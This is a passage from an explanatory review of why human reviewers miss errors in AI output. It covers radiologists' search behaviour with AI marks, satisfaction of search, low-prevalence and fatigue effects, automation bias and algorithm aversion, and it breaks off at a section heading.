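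Here too, looking at the right spot does not prove that the reviewer checked it. A hospital could record that the reviewer opened the scan, or even that their eyes passed over the kidneys, and the reviewer might still have missed the band.

### Where readers look when an AI marks the image

Surgeons had similar visual aids before radiologists had modern AI marks. Hults and colleagues describe an experiment in which surgeons steered a camera through a model cadaver containing two surprises, a loose screw and an optic nerve hanging into the sinus. With an ordinary display, 12 of 17 surgeons noticed at least one of them. When the display outlined the anatomy over the picture, surgeons steered more accurately, but only 1 of 15 noticed either. A later experiment, in which 73 surgeons and residents only watched a video, found no such drop in noticing. The extra work of handling the equipment, rather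 than the overlay itself, may have caused the misses in the first experiment.

Studies with AI marks have measured readers' gaze as well as their answers. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (Gommers, Verboom and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 radiologists on 150 mammograms, half with cancer, with and without AI support. With the AI, they looked at the cancers for longer (5.4 seconds, up from 4.4) and at less of the breast overall (9.5% of its area, down from 11.1%). They also separated cancers from healthy cases more accurately, with the area under the ROC curve, where 1 is perfect, rising from 0.93 to 0.97.

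Gommers and colleagues describe this as a more efficient search, and it was for these mammograms. But readers' average performance across all cases can improve even if they do worse on the few cancers that the AI fails to mark. Looking at less of the breast would do the most harm in those cases.

Marks don't always narrow the search. In *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues (2026) had three radiologists read 180 chest X-rays with and without boxes the radiologists believed came from an AI. When a box correctly marked a nodule, they looked at the nodule 1.3 seconds sooner and for 1.3 seconds longer, and their gaze covered 10.5 percentage points more of the lungs. They took almost five seconds longer over each X-ray. Perhaps the box prompted them to check the rest of the image too.

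Matsumoto and colleagues included 12 X-rays with a nodule but no box. Two of the radiologists did slightly better on these in the session with boxes, going from 7 right to 8 and from 5 to 7, but the third went from 8 to 2. This radiologist was also the fastest and agreed with the boxes, or their absence, in 95% of all the cases. Three readers and 12 X-rays are too few to establish how common such readers are, but an average of the three would have hidden this radiologist's drop.

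*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence about unmarked cancers. Ten readers from the British breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without AI and read them again six weeks later with it. The researchers had deliberately included 14 cancers that the AI missed. The median share of these cancers that readers detected fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it.

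The readers' gaze changed much less. On the missed cancer cases, they made 0.44 fixations (pauses of the eyes) per second instead of 0.47. Fixations also became slightly shorter, at 0.54 seconds instead of 0.56, though the accounts differ on which mammograms this applies to. The conference abstract reports it for healthy mammograms that the AI had wrongly marked, while *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, AuntMinnie's news report on the journal version, reports it for the missed cancers.

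The breast radiologist Filippo Pesapane seems to overstate the eye-tracking data when he writes, in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* (2026), that they explained the mechanism because the readers' search contracted. The rate of fixations fell by only 6%, while sensitivity fell by nearly half. The figures also describe whole cases, so they don't show whether readers stopped looking at the cancer or looked at it and dismissed it.

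Another result suggests that the readers' judgments changed. On the 14 healthy mammograms that the AI had wrongly marked, readers cleared more women with the AI than without it (39%, up from 21%). If they were following the marks, they should have cleared fewer. They may have become less willing to recall anyone in the second round, which would explain part of both results. Or a low AI score may have reassured them about findings that had worried them before. In one normal case, the AI gave its three marks scores of 35%, 35% and 10%, and the number of readers who wrongly marked something fell from six to two.

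### The case for marks

A mark can prevent some of the misses described above by drawing the reader's eyes to a place they might have skipped and giving them a reason to keep looking there. An AI also doesn't get tired or distracted. *Why we still miss breast cancers* shows the mammogram of a 44-year-old woman that a radiologist read as normal on a particularly busy day. The software later flagged a suspicious area in the right breast. A second human reader might have caught it too, but many screening programmes don't have enough readers.

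The largest piece of evidence in favour of AI support is the Swedish MASAI trial, summarised in *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* (Conti, Capetti and colleagues, 2026). Screening with AI support found 244 cancers and standard screening by two radiologists found 203, in groups of about the same size, with no increase in false alarms. Of the 41 extra cancers, 22 were in situ, meaning they had not spread into the surrounding tissue, and some of those might never have caused harm. The AI also decided which women got one reader and which got two, so the extra detections can't all be due to the marks it made on the images. The readers first examined each mammogram without the marks, which may have protected them from the narrowing of attention that marks can cause.

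These results are compatible with the large drop that Taib and colleagues found. Suppose an AI marks 90% of cancers, and the lack of a mark on the other 10% lowers readers' detection of those by 32 percentage points. That lowers overall detection by 3.2 points, which a gain of 3.6 points on the marked cancers would offset. The 32 points come from cases that the researchers chose because the AI had failed on them, so this is only an illustration. But it shows how a screening programme could find more cancers in total while its readers miss more of the ones that the AI leaves unmarked, which look to them like healthy mammograms.

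## When reviewers stop looking: first finds, rare errors and fatigue

Suppose the AI draft for the man with the horseshoe kidney contains both mistakes, the two normal kidneys and the uterus. A radiologist deletes the uterus and may feel that the checking is done. Whether the radiologist also finds the kidney error may depend on having just found another error (which psychologists study as satisfaction of search), on how often the software makes errors (the low-prevalence effect), and on how long the radiologist has been working (the vigilance decrement). All three lead to missed errors, so they are easy to confuse, but a remedy for one may do nothing for the others.

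### Missing the second abnormality

In 1962, William Tuddenham proposed that radiologists who find one abnormality feel satisfied and stop searching before they find the rest. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* credits him with naming this "satisfaction of search". Misses after a first find account for up to a third of some kinds of reading error, according to *From "satisfaction of search" to "subsequent search misses"*. Nobody tested Tuddenham's explanation for about 30 years.

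Kevin Berbaum and colleagues began testing it in 1990. They took chest X-rays that showed a real abnormality and added a simulated lung nodule to a copy of each. Readers missed the real abnormality more often in the version with the nodule. Because the two versions were otherwise identical, the nodule had to be the cause.

However, the timing did not fit Tuddenham's explanation. In a 1991 experiment, radiologists spent about as long on X-rays with the added nodule as on those without it. In 1998, Berbaum's group found that readers' eyes rested on the real abnormality for as long with the nodule as without it. Cognitive psychologists later renamed the effect "subsequent search misses", which describes the error without assuming that satisfaction causes it.

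Finding one target may bias people towards finding others of the same kind. In a simulated baggage check with close to 100 possible targets, people missed fewer second targets when these resembled the first, and fewest when the two were identical. But they still missed some identical ones, so this bias can't fully explain the misses.

The first find might also take up attention and memory that people need for the rest of the search. In one experiment, people missed fewer second targets when the first disappeared from the screen after they found it. In another, people were more likely to miss a second target if their eyes reached it 200 to 500 milliseconds after the first, when they were probably still processing the first. In a 1995 study by Samuel and colleagues, radiologists' eyes landed on about 90% of the abnormalities they missed. This fits the explanation fairly well, because it means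 that ending the search too soon did not cause most of those misses.

Early stopping has still gained support recently. Hollingworth, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Satisfaction of search*, point out that total reading time includes the time a reader spends examining and reporting the first find, which can hide a shorter search for anything else. Berbaum's group had seen signs of this in a 2013 experiment with chest CT scans. When a nodule was added, readers spent 9 seconds longer on the slices that contained it and 12 seconds less on the others.

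Hollingworth and colleagues therefore measured search time separately. They asked 60 people to find semi-transparent faces in photographs of forests. Each photograph came in three versions, with an obvious face, a faint face, or both. People found 58% of the faint faces that appeared alone and 48% of those that appeared with an obvious face. When they missed a faint face, they searched for 16.5 seconds if they had found nothing and 12.8 seconds if they had found the obvious face. People who usually searched longer after a first find also found more of the faint faces.

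Comparisons of this kind can exaggerate the effect if they count only the faint faces that people found second, because that leaves out the ones that were easy enough to find first. Hollingworth and colleagues corrected for this by calculating how many faint faces people should find after an obvious one if the first find did no harm:

expected share = pq / (pq + 1 − p)

Here p is the share of faint faces that people found when they appeared alone (0.58), and q is the share of double finds in which the obvious face came first (about 0.88). The formula gives about 55%, but people found 46%, so finding the obvious face first did seem to make them more likely to miss the faint one.

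Eighteen radiologists who did the same task had a larger drop, from 69% to 50%. They were looking for faces in forests, with an average limit of 30 seconds per picture, so the result doesn't show how often they miss second abnormalities at work. But their training evidently didn't protect them. Early stopping may not be the only cause. A radiologist might stop too soon on one scan and, on the next, look straight at a second abnormality but miss it because they are still thinking about the first.

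### After an AI mark or a corrected error

A correct AI mark gives the reader a first find without searching. Conti and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which a breast radiologist confirms a lesion the AI flagged, stops looking, and misses suspicious calcium deposits in the other breast.

In *Does Computer-Aided Diagnosis for Lung Tumors Change Satisfaction of Search*, Berbaum and Caldwell tested whether a computer-marked nodule affects how well readers detect other abnormalities. Sixteen readers viewed 57 chest X-rays with and without an added nodule, which a simulated computer mark always located correctly. Readers were slightly worse at detecting the real abnormalities when the marked nodule was present, and the area under the ROC curve fell from 0.68 to 0.65.

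So a correct mark doesn't prevent satisfaction of search. The experiment doesn't show that the mark makes it worse, because the drop was about the same size as in an earlier experiment where readers had to find the nodule themselves. Readers with marks did seem more reluctant to report anything (p = 0.052), which Berbaum and Caldwell thought might mean they searched less.

A mark in the wrong place can make people miss what they are looking for, especially if they are used to the marks being right. Moher, Delos Reyes and Drew (2024), in *Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search*, had 163 people look for a T among Ls, sometimes with a red circle around one letter. In displays that contained a T, the circle was on it 75% of the time for one group and 25% for a second, while a third group saw no circles. When the circle was on the wrong letter, people used to reliable circles found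 the T 42% of the time, compared with 63% for people who never saw circles. People used to unreliable circles did about as well as those who saw none (62%).

The group with reliable circles also gave up sooner. On displays with no T, they answered after 3.3 seconds when a circle marked one of the Ls, while the group without circles took 4.4 seconds. The reliable circles still raised the overall share of Ts that people found from 63% to 78%. As with the breast-screening AI, people did better on average but worse on the targets that the marks missed.

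Nobody seems to have tested whether correcting one error in an AI draft makes a reviewer miss a second one in the same draft. The experiments with nodules and faces suggest that it could. If so, the radiologist who deletes the mention of a uterus would be more likely to approve what the draft says about the kidneys. An odd error would then also do harm by cutting short the search that might have found a plausible one.

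A visible error in one output may make reviewers more likely, not less, to catch an error in the next. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 programmers completed six tasks with an AI coding agent. In some tasks the agent's code contained a silent defect, which passed the automatic checks, and in others a defect that made the checks fail. Programmers caught 50% of the silent defects that came directly after a visible failure, but only 9% when one task with correct code came in between.

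The 9% comes from only six people, who caught one defect in 11 attempts. Some defects were far harder to find than others, but the difference remained after adjusting for this. Overall, programmers caught silent defects about as often after a visible failure (40%) as before one (39%). If a failure makes people more careful, the effect seems to fade within a task or two. A new task also starts a new search, so the programmer has no reason to feel that the job is already done.

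### When errors are rare

Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner measured the low-prevalence effect in 2005. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* reports that people in their study missed 7% of targets when half of the displays contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

Some of these misses may have been accidental key presses. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) argues that people who hardly ever see a target get used to answering quickly, and that they catch many of their own mistakes if they can correct their last answer. This explanation seems less likely for radiologists, who have to complete a report on each case.

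Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, found a similar effect among specialists in breast imaging. Over nine months, they added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of an urban hospital, slowly enough that only about 1% of all cases had cancer. Later, six of the hospital's 14 participating radiologists read the same 100 mammograms in a single session, where 50% had cancer. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% in the session. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six radiologists in the session.

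The clinic and the session differed in more than the number of cancers. In the session, the radiologists knew they were in a study, and no patient would face more tests because of their answers. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation can't explain the gap, since radiologists should try harder for patients they believe are real. But radiologists may be more willing to call a mammogram suspicious when it won't lead to a biopsy, so the setting may account for some of the gap.

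The radiologists also raised fewer false alarms in the clinic, on 20% of the healthy mammograms instead of 27%, though this difference was not statistically significant. We can put these figures into the formulas for sensitivity and criterion:

| | Cancers found | False alarms | Sensitivity (d′) | Criterion (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic, about 1% with cancer | 70% | 20% | 1.37 | 0.16 |
| Session, 50% with cancer | 88% | 27% | 1.79 | −0.28 |

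The radiologists needed more evidence in the clinic before they called a mammogram suspicious. They also seem to have been less able to tell cancers from healthy cases there. But each mammogram had only one reader in the clinic, and a difference in sensitivity of that size could easily be chance. Chance is a less likely explanation for the shift in criterion. An earlier laboratory study by Gur and colleagues, which Evans and colleagues cite, found that changing the share of cancers did not change the area under radiologists' ROC curve.

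People probably search for less time as well. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, describes the typical low-prevalence pattern as fewer hits and fewer false alarms, which suggests that people apply a stricter criterion and quit sooner when they haven't found a target. For a reviewer of AI drafts, that would mean dismissing an odd band of tissue as a loop of bowel, or stopping before scrolling down to it.

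The low-prevalence effect implies that as an AI makes fewer errors, reviewers miss a larger share of them. Suppose a reviewer misses errors at the same rates as the people in the 2005 experiment. If the AI is wrong 10% of the time, the reviewer misses 16% of the errors, and 1.6% of all outputs are still wrong after review. If a new version is wrong 1% of the time, the reviewer misses 30% of the errors, and 0.3% of outputs are still wrong. The new version makes a tenth as many errors, but the share of outputs still wrong after review falls only about fivefold.

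The better AI is still much safer in this example. Even a reviewer who missed all its errors would let through 1%, less than the 1.6% that got past the more careful reviewer of the worse AI. But each error the better AI makes is nearly twice as likely to get through, so an organisation that assumes its reviewers still catch 84% of errors will underestimate how many reach patients or customers.

The type of error may matter more than the overall error rate. *The ultra-rare-item effect* (2014) reports that detection falls steeply for the rarest items in a game where players look for 78 kinds of illegal item. Thirty of these each appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players spotted those only 27% of the time, compared with 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*.

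A reviewer might correct several AI drafts a day and almost never see a particular kind of error. Even software that got every horseshoe kidney wrong would make that mistake in only about 0.2% of abdominal scans.

### Time on task and long hours

Radar operators in the Second World War began to miss aircraft and submarines after 30 to 45 minutes on duty. Norman Mackworth then had Royal Air Force observers watch a clock hand for two hours and report whenever it moved two steps at once instead of one. They began to miss more of the double steps after about half an hour. Psychologists call this fall in detection during a monitoring task the vigilance decrement.

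A moment's inattention is enough to miss the jump of a clock hand, but an AI draft stays on the screen until the reviewer has finished with it, and so does a mammogram. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) examined the work of 360 specialists who read mammograms from more than a million women in England. The specialists detected as many cancers near the end of a run of 200 women, read without a break of 20 minutes or more, as they did at the start.

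Their criterion did become stricter. They recalled 4.7% of women for more tests at the start of a run but only 3.2% by the 200th woman, and their average time per woman fell from 74 seconds to 55. Most of the recalls they stopped making would have been false alarms. The order of the cases doesn't explain the change, because in half of the trial the two specialists reading each batch went through it in opposite directions, and both showed the same pattern.

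These specialists chose their own pace and took breaks when they wanted, which may have protected them. A Norwegian study of 148 radiologists, which Taylor-Phillips and colleagues discuss, did find a small decline. Over the first 100 cases in a sitting, the radiologists' cancer detection rate fell by 5% and their false alarm rate by 19%. This might be the same shift in criterion. The English specialists may have avoided missing more cancers because they recalled women on weaker evidence to begin with.

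Long working days do seem to cause errors. *Fatigue in radiology* describes a study of ten residents on shifts of more than ten hours. Their reports contained major discrepancies 2% of the time in the last two hours and 1% of the time earlier. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* describes another experiment, in which radiologists detected fewer fractures and had more trouble focusing their eyes after a day of reading than before it. The drop in detection was larger for residents than for senior radiologists.

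*Effect of Shift, Schedule, and Volume on Interpretive Accuracy* (Hanna, Lamoureux and colleagues, 2018) found 4,294 major discrepancies in 2.9 million examinations, with a peak 10 to 12 hours into a shift. Shifts with a discrepancy averaged 119 examinations, compared with 68 across all shifts. This comparison overstates the effect of workload because a radiologist who reads more scans has more chances to make a mistake, even if the risk per scan stays the same.

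Rest and a lighter workload may prevent many fatigue errors. In *Reflections on training and management of junior radiologists*, emergency reports written at night needed correction no more often than those written during the day. The hospital limited shifts to 12 hours and required a day of rest before each night shift. The radiologists also wrote fewer reports at night, about 20 an hour compared with 26 during the day.

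There is much less evidence about tiredness in people who review AI output. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, programmers caught 28% of the silent defects in the first half of the session and 51% in the second half. Between the halves, they saw the results of their first three tasks, and learning that they had missed defects probably made them more careful. Any tiredness was too slight to cancel this out. But the session had only six tasks, far less than a day's work, and no study seems to have followed reviewers of AI output through a full shift.

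### Tired, or used to finding nothing?

Reviewers can become less careful because they are tired or because they have learned to expect no errors, and people often confuse the two. AHRQ, an American agency for healthcare research, warns that clinicians may become less vigilant if an AI rarely makes errors, and calls this "vigilance decrement". But Mackworth's observers got worse because they had been watching for a long time. Clinicians who have seen 500 correct drafts may check the next one lightly even when they are well rested.

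Patrick Hall of the George Washington University School of Business made a similar point to bankers who review the work of AI agents. He said in American Banker's *Another potential AI problem* that people's brains tune out if they check a system every day and find nothing wrong. This is an opinion, but several experiments support the idea that expectation can reduce checking even without fatigue.

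In the experiment by Moher and colleagues, both groups with circles did the same number of trials with the same images, so they should have been about equally tired, but only the group with reliable circles quit early. *Great expectations* reports that minor differences in the initial instructions greatly changed how people searched when they got no feedback. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI reviewer given the true error rate of the drafts it was reviewing made fewer checks when the rate was lower. This isn't direct evidence about people, but a language model can't get tired, so checking less when errors are rare doesn't require fatigue.

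The English mammography results are harder to classify. The specialists recalled fewer women as they worked through a long run of mostly normal mammograms, which may be because they had learned to expect normal ones. But their recall rate started again at 4.7% after a break of at least 20 minutes, and at 5% after at least eight hours, as we would expect if rest mattered. Perhaps an expectation builds up during a sitting and fades when the specialist does something else.

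Reviewers may not notice either change in themselves. In the coding experiment, programmers rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of the cases where they missed a silent defect. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative, since these tended to be higher on tasks where they caught the defect.

To find out which problem a team has, a manager could compare catch rates early and late in the day, and before and after breaks. If reviewers do equally badly at all hours, more rest is unlikely to help much. Asking them to stay alert to every output could backfire. Leigh Coney, a consultant whose paper American Banker describes, warns that people who try this will exhaust themselves and make more mistakes.

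| Effect | Likely cause | Signature in the data | Remedy it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction of search | The first find ends the search early or takes up attention | People miss the same error more often when the output contains another one | Start a fresh search after each find, with the first one out of sight |
| Low-prevalence effect | People learn that errors are rare | More misses and usually fewer false alarms, at any time of day | Let reviewers see errors more often, for instance by planting known ones, and tell them what they missed |
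| Vigilance decrement | Unbroken monitoring | The catch rate falls during a session and recovers after a break | Breaks, and a pace that reviewers set themselves |
| Reader fatigue | Long hours and heavy workloads | More errors per case late in a shift | Shorter shifts, lighter loads and rest between shifts |

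## Automation bias: accepting the machine's answer

A well-rested radiologist can notice the band of tissue joining the kidneys and still sign the software's draft because they trust its answer more than the scan.

In the 1990s, the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka studied how pilots use automated cockpit systems. Autopilots had not eliminated crashes, partly because crews relied too heavily on imperfect guidance, a tendency Mosier and Skitka called automation bias. *Black Box Warning*, a paper on AI advice about infectious diseases, recounts the argument by Skitka and colleagues that an automated cue makes people less likely to look for other information or to think hard about the information they have.

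### Wrong advice, missing flags and complacency

Automation bias can lead to errors of commission or omission. In a commission error, a person acts on wrong advice, like a pilot who shuts down a healthy engine because of a false fire warning. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it, like a pilot who overlooks a low fuel reading because no alarm has sounded. The British mammogram readers who missed more cancers when an AI did not mark them seem to have made omission errors.

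A single sentence in an AI draft can cause both errors. If a patient's kidneys are joined, "Two kidneys of normal size and position" is a false statement that the radiologist may accept, and it also gives no warning of the join. A reviewer can at least check a false statement against the scan, but has no cue about where to look when a warning is missing.

Automation complacency is reduced monitoring of a system that has usually been right, while automation bias appears in the decisions people make with a machine's advice. In a 2010 review, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey linked complacency to situations where people have several tasks and shift their attention away from the automated one. They also argued that complacency and bias overlap because inattention contributes to both. A radiologist who signs a software-drafted report without opening the scan is complacent, even if the draft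 is right. If the radiologist studies the scan and signs anyway, they have monitored the software adequately but still deferred to it.

Shorter reading times alone don't show that readers have become complacent. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening*, AI support cut the average time to double-read a mammogram from 21 seconds to 13. Sensitivity fell by 7%, but specificity (the share of healthy women readers correctly cleared) rose by 28%. The readers may have skipped some checks that would have found cancers and others that would only have raised false alarms.

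### Radiologists with a simulated AI

In an often-cited experiment, *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale that helps doctors decide what to do next. Each mammogram came with a category that an AI had supposedly suggested. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists some reason to trust the system, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

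| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even very experienced radiologists, who averaged more than 15 years of experience, gave mammograms the wrong category more than half the time when the AI's suggestion was wrong, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). Inexperienced radiologists were especially likely to follow suggestions that overstated how suspicious a mammogram was.

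The table has no column for radiologists working alone, so it doesn't show how much harm the wrong suggestions did. If inexperienced radiologists would have got 60% right without any suggestion, the wrong suggestions lowered their accuracy by 40 percentage points and the right ones raised it by 20. If they would have got 75% right, the drop was 55 points and the gain was 5.

The study also used no real AI. The researchers chose the suggestions, and 30% of those after the practice set were wrong. Sánchez (2026) lists both points as limitations in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning. It's hard to say whether radiologists would do better or worse in practice. Those who meet an error every few cases have more chances to become suspicious, so they might do worse with a better AI whose errors are rare. But they might also take more care when a real patient depends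 on the answer.

*Black Box Warning* describes a study from clinical practice in which clinicians accepted a computer's wrong diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in about a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary drugs. A quarter is much lower than the share in the mammography experiment, but the tasks are too different to compare directly.

### Does experience protect people?

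*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025) includes the baseline that the mammography experiment lacks, and it used commercial software instead of invented suggestions. Nine radiologists looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in artery walls, on 20 brain scans. Each radiologist read every scan with and without the AI's marks, at least four weeks apart. On ten of the scans, the software had marked something harmless.

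The three least experienced readers were certain that there was no aneurysm at those places in 19 of 30 readings without the marks, but in only 7 with them. They also recommended a follow-up MRI for 21 of the 30 false alarms, up from 9. The three general radiologists went from 18 certain readings to 14, which could easily be chance, and the three neuroradiologists stayed at 19.

The least experienced readers also gained the most from the software. They found 69% of the real aneurysms without it and all of them with it. Their specificity fell from 81% to 66%, although the drop was not statistically significant. A hospital might accept lower specificity, since a missed aneurysm can be fatal and most of the extra follow-ups were MRI scans.

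With only three readers at each level, one unusual person could account for much of the difference between the groups. The experiment also focused on false marks, so it provides little evidence about omission errors. Many readers assumed the company had tuned the software to catch nearly everything, and they worried little about aneurysms it might miss. Experience may not help much against omission errors if experienced readers make the same assumption.

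Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect of training in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*. They gave 20 radiology residents written descriptions of 15 invented breast cases, each with an AI's estimate of the cancer risk. Each resident saw correct estimates for some cases and incorrect ones for others, then chose a BI-RADS category and a plan, such as a biopsy or a return to annual screening.

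Residents early in their training chose the right plan 77% of the time when the estimate was correct, but 45% of the time when it was wrong. Their accuracy in choosing a category fell from 57% to 39%. Residents who had completed a rotation in breast imaging hardly changed on either measure (91% to 89% for the plan, and 88% to 85% for the category). The most worrying drop was in malignant cases, where wrong estimates reduced the early residents' rate of correct plans from 92% to 48%.

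Residents chose the right category in 93 readings where the AI's estimate was wrong, but in 18 of these (19%) they still chose a plan that matched the AI's mistake. Dusunceli Atman and colleagues interpret this as residents handing over responsibility for the decision. Some of the 18 may have been ordinary mistakes, since residents also chose the wrong plan in 16% of readings where the estimate was right.

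Fear of blame could produce the same pattern. In the aneurysm experiment, two radiologists said they would feel compelled to follow up an AI's mark for legal reasons, even if they doubted it showed an aneurysm. More training in reading scans would not change that decision, but a hospital policy protecting radiologists who overrule the AI might.

### Doctors who knew that AI makes mistakes

A more direct remedy might be to train people to use AI. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers deliberately put errors in three of the six recommendations.

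These physicians scored 73.3% for their diagnostic reasoning, while those with unaltered recommendations scored 84.9%. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points. Both scores are averages over all six cases, only three of which had errors. If the errors didn't lower scores on the other three, the adjusted drop on the cases with errors was about 28 points. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, so the drop may have been larger still among those who read the wrong advice.

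Like the mammography experiment, the trial compared flawed AI advice with good AI advice, not with no advice. Some of the 14-point difference may therefore come from physicians missing out on good advice rather than being misled by bad advice. All the physicians had also received AI training, which may have prevented some errors but evidently not all of them.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a study in which health professionals performing a simulated diagnostic task were significantly less accurate with wrong AI advice than with none. Wrong advice can therefore reduce accuracy, not just fail to improve it.

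### When following the label seems to confirm it

Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested whether doctors who follow wrong advice learn from the results. They ran two experiments, with 105 and 118 physicians. Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients with a rare disease. An AI had supposedly classified 30 of them as highly sensitive to a new drug and 30 as less sensitive. The physician decided whether to give each patient the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

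The classification was meaningless. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whatever their label. In the second, 70% recovered either way, so the drug did nothing. At the end, the physicians rated how well the drug worked for each group on a scale from 0 to 100. The right answers were 50 for both groups in the first experiment and 0 for both in the second.

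| | Share given the drug | Average rating of the drug | Right answer | Patients who took the drug and recovered (expected) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, "highly sensitive" | 89% | 69.5 | 50 | 19 of 30 |
| Experiment 1, "less sensitive" | 56% | 51.0 | 50 | 12 of 30 |
| Experiment 2, "highly sensitive" | 78% | 67.6 | 0 | 16 of 30 |
| Experiment 2, "less sensitive" | 37% | 47.2 | 0 | 8 of 30 |

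The last column, calculated from the averages in Vinas and colleagues' paper, suggests why the physicians didn't discover the mistake. They gave the drug more often to patients whom the AI called highly sensitive, so they saw more of those patients take it and recover. A physician who remembered successes without working out the recovery rate would have seen the label confirmed repeatedly. To discover the error, physicians had to compare patients who got the drug with patients who did not, but physicians who trusted the label withheld the drug from few "highly sensitive" patients.

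Something similar could happen with AI drafts. A radiologist who accepts an incorrect "two normal kidneys" usually doesn't find out about the error, and so remembers the case as another correct draft.

The experiments don't show that physicians trusted the label because it came from an AI. Vinas and colleagues had no comparison group whose labels came from a human expert or a laboratory test. The physicians also knew nothing else about the patients, whereas a doctor in practice would have a medical history to compare with the label. The participants came from the platform Prolific and reported their own profession.

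### The same advice from a human

Researchers can test whether people respond to the machine or only to the advice by presenting the same advice and changing its stated source. In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) did this with 138 radiologists and 127 doctors in internal or emergency medicine. Each diagnosed eight chest X-rays using written advice, which was wrong for two of them. Human experts had written all the advice, but some of the doctors believed it came from an AI.

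Wrong advice made both groups much less accurate, and the label made no significant difference to their diagnoses. Radiologists rated the advice as lower in quality when they thought an AI had produced it, but they were no better at rejecting it when it was wrong.

Gaube and colleagues also describe some doctors as susceptible and others as critical, but their results for radiologists are poor evidence that some are much more gullible than others. The radiologists received wrong advice on two cases, and 28% got both wrong while 28% got both right. If every radiologist had an even chance of resisting each piece of wrong advice, we would expect 25% to get both wrong and 25% to get both right.

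A larger experiment did find an effect of the label, but only for one type of error. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise with a suggested grade of 5 out of 10 and asked what grade it deserved. Some teachers saw work that deserved an 8, so the suggestion was too harsh, while others saw work that deserved a 2, so it was too generous. The researchers told half the teachers that a colleague had given the grade and half that an AI had.

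When the suggestion was too harsh, teachers who thought it came from a colleague ended up an average of 1.38 points from the fair grade, while those who thought it came from an AI ended up 1.58 points away, or 14% further. After adjusting for the teachers' subject, region and other characteristics, the researchers estimated the difference at 0.30 points, or 22% of the colleague group's 1.38-point average. When the suggestion was too generous, its supposed source made no significant difference.

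The teachers left a large error in place under either label. The harsh grade was three points too low, and nearly half of that error remained even when they thought the grade came from a colleague. The AI label added at most 0.3 points to the remaining error. This fits what Gaube and colleagues found with X-rays, where people moved towards whatever advice they were given, and labelling it as AI mattered much less.

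It isn't clear why the label mattered only for harsh grades. In Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, Megalokonomou said that people take strictness in an AI as a sign of competence. But the teachers rated the AI as less able than the human grader even when the grade was harsh. They gave these ratings after deciding on a grade, so they may have been justifying that decision.

### People who reject good advice

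People also reject an algorithm's advice when they should take it, which psychologists call algorithm aversion. Medical Economics reports that about 75% of studies on the subject have found this aversion, sometimes even after researchers told people the algorithm was more accurate than they were. It also reports that the aversion is strongest among highly trained experts. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a 2024 statement by five radiology societies, warns of both problems.

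In a trial of diagnosis by Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, physicians may have ignored good answers from GPT-4. Physicians with access to the model scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, while the model alone scored 92%, according to Sánchez. If the physicians had copied good answers from the model, they would have scored much higher. But they may instead have received poorer answers because they asked the model poorer questions than the researchers did.

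In an experiment by Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues, professional radiologists gave an AI's predictions too little weight compared with their own judgment, and access to the predictions did not consistently improve their diagnoses. The radiologists also treated the AI's prediction as independent evidence, although it drew partly on the same information as their own reading. This second mistake can make radiologists overconfident when the AI agrees with them. If a radiologist and an AI both expect two separate kidneys, their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement between two readers who make unrelated mistakes.

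### What decides which way people err?

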